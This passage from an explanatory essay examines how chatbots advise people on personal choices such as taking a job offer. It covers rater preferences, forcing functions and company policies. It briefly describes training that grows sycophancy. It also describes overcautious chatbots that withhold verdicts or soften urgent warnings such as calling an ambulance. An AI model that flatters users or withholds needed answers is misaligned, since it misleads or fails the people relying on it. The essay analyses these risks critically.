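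The wording of the question did affect people's choices, by an estimated 2 to 13 percentage points. But 53.1% is close enough to an even split that it could be chance, so we can't conclude that people thought the less directive replies were better for independent thinking. The 46% also shows only a mild preference for the more directive replies, since people chose the less directive reply almost half the time without any encouragement.

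Training can amplify even a small preference. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the less directive reply scores 0.16 lower than the verdict if 46% of people prefer it, as in the first question, and 0.12 higher if 53.1% do, as in the second. Suppose a chatbot originally gives each kind of reply half the time. In the idealised version of training used earlier to show how sycophancy grows, with β at 5, training on answers to the first question would reduce the share of less directive replies to 31%, while training on answers to the second would increase it to 65%. If the true figure for the second question were 50%, the share would stay at half.

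Developers who train a chatbot on immediate ratings could therefore unintentionally teach it to give verdicts. Kumar and colleagues also found that raters' preferences depended on the question they were asked. Human replies polished by an LLM ranked first when raters chose the best advice overall, but replies that GPT-4o had written and then revised ranked first when they chose the advice with the greatest long-term benefit.

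Asking raters about the long term measures only their guesses. The 198 participants were judging replies to other people's questions, so none of them had to live with the advice. Asking users several weeks later would give better evidence, although their values might have changed by then. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether less directive replies change what people ask for or decide.

### Making people think before they see the advice

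Developers can also change when people see the advice without changing the advice itself. A cognitive forcing function is a design that interrupts quick acceptance, for example by making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to name an alternative before settling on a diagnosis.

In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found that such designs reduced people's reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did, but people disliked the most effective ones. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between better decisions and ease of use. A company that chose its designs by user ratings would probably drop the ones that worked best.

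In 2023, Danry and colleagues asked 204 people to judge whether divisive claims followed logically from the reasons given for them. People spotted more flawed arguments when an AI turned its explanation into a question than when it simply stated the explanation. But the AI was always right, so the experiment did not test whether questions from a mistaken AI could mislead people.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need the most protection. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing people to think first made them more likely to accept an AI's mistakes. It also notes that doctors can become so used to alerts that they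 ignore them.

Giving people only part of an answer has not worked especially well either. In another experiment that *AI Watchdog* cites, people were less likely to rely on wrong answers when they saw a partial solution than when they saw no explanation, but they were least likely to when they saw a complete solution. People may need to see the whole argument to find the mistake. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that showing sources can help people reject wrong answers. For the employee, a link to the tax authority's page on share options might be more useful than a compulsory pause.

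Most of this research measures how often people accept wrong answers, but "take the offer" is neither right nor wrong in that sense. Friction could still help the employee catch factual mistakes. They could also write down their view before asking and compare it with their view afterwards. If they went from 30% inclined to quit to 50% an hour later, they could ask themselves which reason had moved them. They should keep this note from the chatbot, which may simply agree with them if it knows which way they lean.

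A pause might also make it easier to postpone the decision. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer any question. Those with access to AI advice declined less often, even when the advice was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. For someone choosing between jobs, "I don't know yet" can be the best answer. If the employee is still unsure, they could ask the start-up for another week, but a confident reply from the AI might make them feel they already know enough.

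### What companies have promised

OpenAI adopted a less directive approach to personal decisions in August 2025. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it wrote that when someone asks, "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT shouldn't give an answer but should help them think it through by asking questions and weighing pros and cons. The company called this "guiding—not deciding" and said that new behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions would follow soon. It also said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, not just whether people liked an answer in the moment.

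OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, contains broader rules. In early 2025, OpenAI summarised one part of it as a duty to "empower users to make their own best decisions". Models should not steer people with an agenda, and should try to understand users' goals, clarify uncertain details and give critical feedback when appropriate. A chatbot that followed these rules would ask why the employee wants to leave and tell them if their plan had a serious flaw.

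Some of the rules are firm limits and others are defaults that users can change. OpenAI explained in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that a model's tone can adapt to the conversation, but only an explicit instruction should override its objectivity. An employee who writes "give me only the case for leaving" could therefore get a one-sided answer, but should not get one merely for sounding keen to go.

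OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully follow the Model Spec. Training can lag behind changes to the document, teach the wrong behaviour by accident or fail to cover unusual situations. In OpenAI's tests, overall compliance for its later GPT-5 models was in the mid-to-high 80s. That average covers all text-related parts of the document, so it does not show how often the models comply when someone asks about a break-up or a job.

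Cheng and colleagues gave seven models the same personal questions, and GPT-5.5 gave oracular replies more often than the others, even when users had not asked for a verdict. This does not prove that ChatGPT breaks OpenAI's rule on high-stakes decisions, because the researchers tested the model outside ChatGPT, which has its own instructions and features, and their questions included everyday matters. OpenAI has also released newer models. But the result gives little sign that the August 2025 policy had made the company's models less directive in general.

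GPT-5.5 often gives oracular replies, while Pradhan and colleagues found that models seldom present a view as their own when users ask about personal choices. These findings are compatible because a reply can be oracular without offering an opinion on what to do. For example, a chatbot supplies a judgment when it tells the employee what their manager's silence means, and a script when it writes their resignation letter, but it can do either without writing "I think you should go".

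Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a similar aim. Under it, Claude should encourage independent thinking over reliance, offer balanced perspectives where relevant and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. But reliance is acceptable if people would endorse it on reflection, and Claude should not give vague answers to avoid controversy, so it could give the employee a frank opinion if they wanted one. The large study of disempowerment in Claude conversations used data from December 2025, so it cannot show whether the published constitution has made a difference.

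### When people need an answer

An employee who asks for a decision and gets three questions may reasonably feel patronised. Ten of the 128 participants in the trial by Tarvirdians and colleagues complained that the chatbot only asked questions or said that they had expected advice. The true number may be higher, because the researchers counted only people who mentioned this in their comments. Kumar and colleagues also surveyed 148 students, and many preferred to discuss a personal problem with a friendly or ordinary chatbot rather than one that acted like a coach.

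A developer whose AI never gave a verdict would be imposing its own view of how people should decide. This objection is much weaker if users can choose between a verdict and help thinking the decision through, but the developer still has to pick a default, and many people will never change it.

Holding back is more dangerous when people need a clear warning. If the employee plans to resign before the start-up has sent a contract, a balanced list of reasons for and against waiting would be bad advice. Someone with chest pain needs the chatbot to tell them to call an ambulance. The right advice in these cases hardly depends on the user's values. But the user is still making a decision, so a model trained on thousands of examples that favor the less directive reply could learn to soften these warnings too.

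A long list also may not help someone in distress. Fonseca and colleagues point out that people under acute stress can take in very little at once, which is why good crisis support starts with listening. A person who has just found out about a partner's affair may not be able to use ten considerations about divorce. One short question and a suggestion to decide nothing that night would probably help more.

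A chatbot that only asks questions is riskiest for people without other advisers, because they must decide with the little they already know. An employee with a friend in the industry can take the questions to that friend and find out what the shares are likely to be worth.

Developers could reduce these problems by treating different parts of a decision differently. A chatbot could be firm about facts and obvious dangers while making its advice depend on the employee's values:

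> I wouldn't resign until you have a signed contract. The start-up could run out of money in eighteen months, and your stake will shrink each time it issues new shares. If you could cope with looking for work again by then, the offer is reasonable. If losing a steady salary would worry you every day, I would stay. Which of these is closer to how you feel?

This reply gives the employee a warning, some information they may not have had and a recommendation for each of two situations. They still have to judge how much security matters to them. None of these studies tested such a reply on people facing a real choice, so we don't know whether it would help them more than a plain verdict. The reply could also steer the employee, because the chatbot chose which two situations to describe and may have left out what troubles them most, such as how their partner would take the news.
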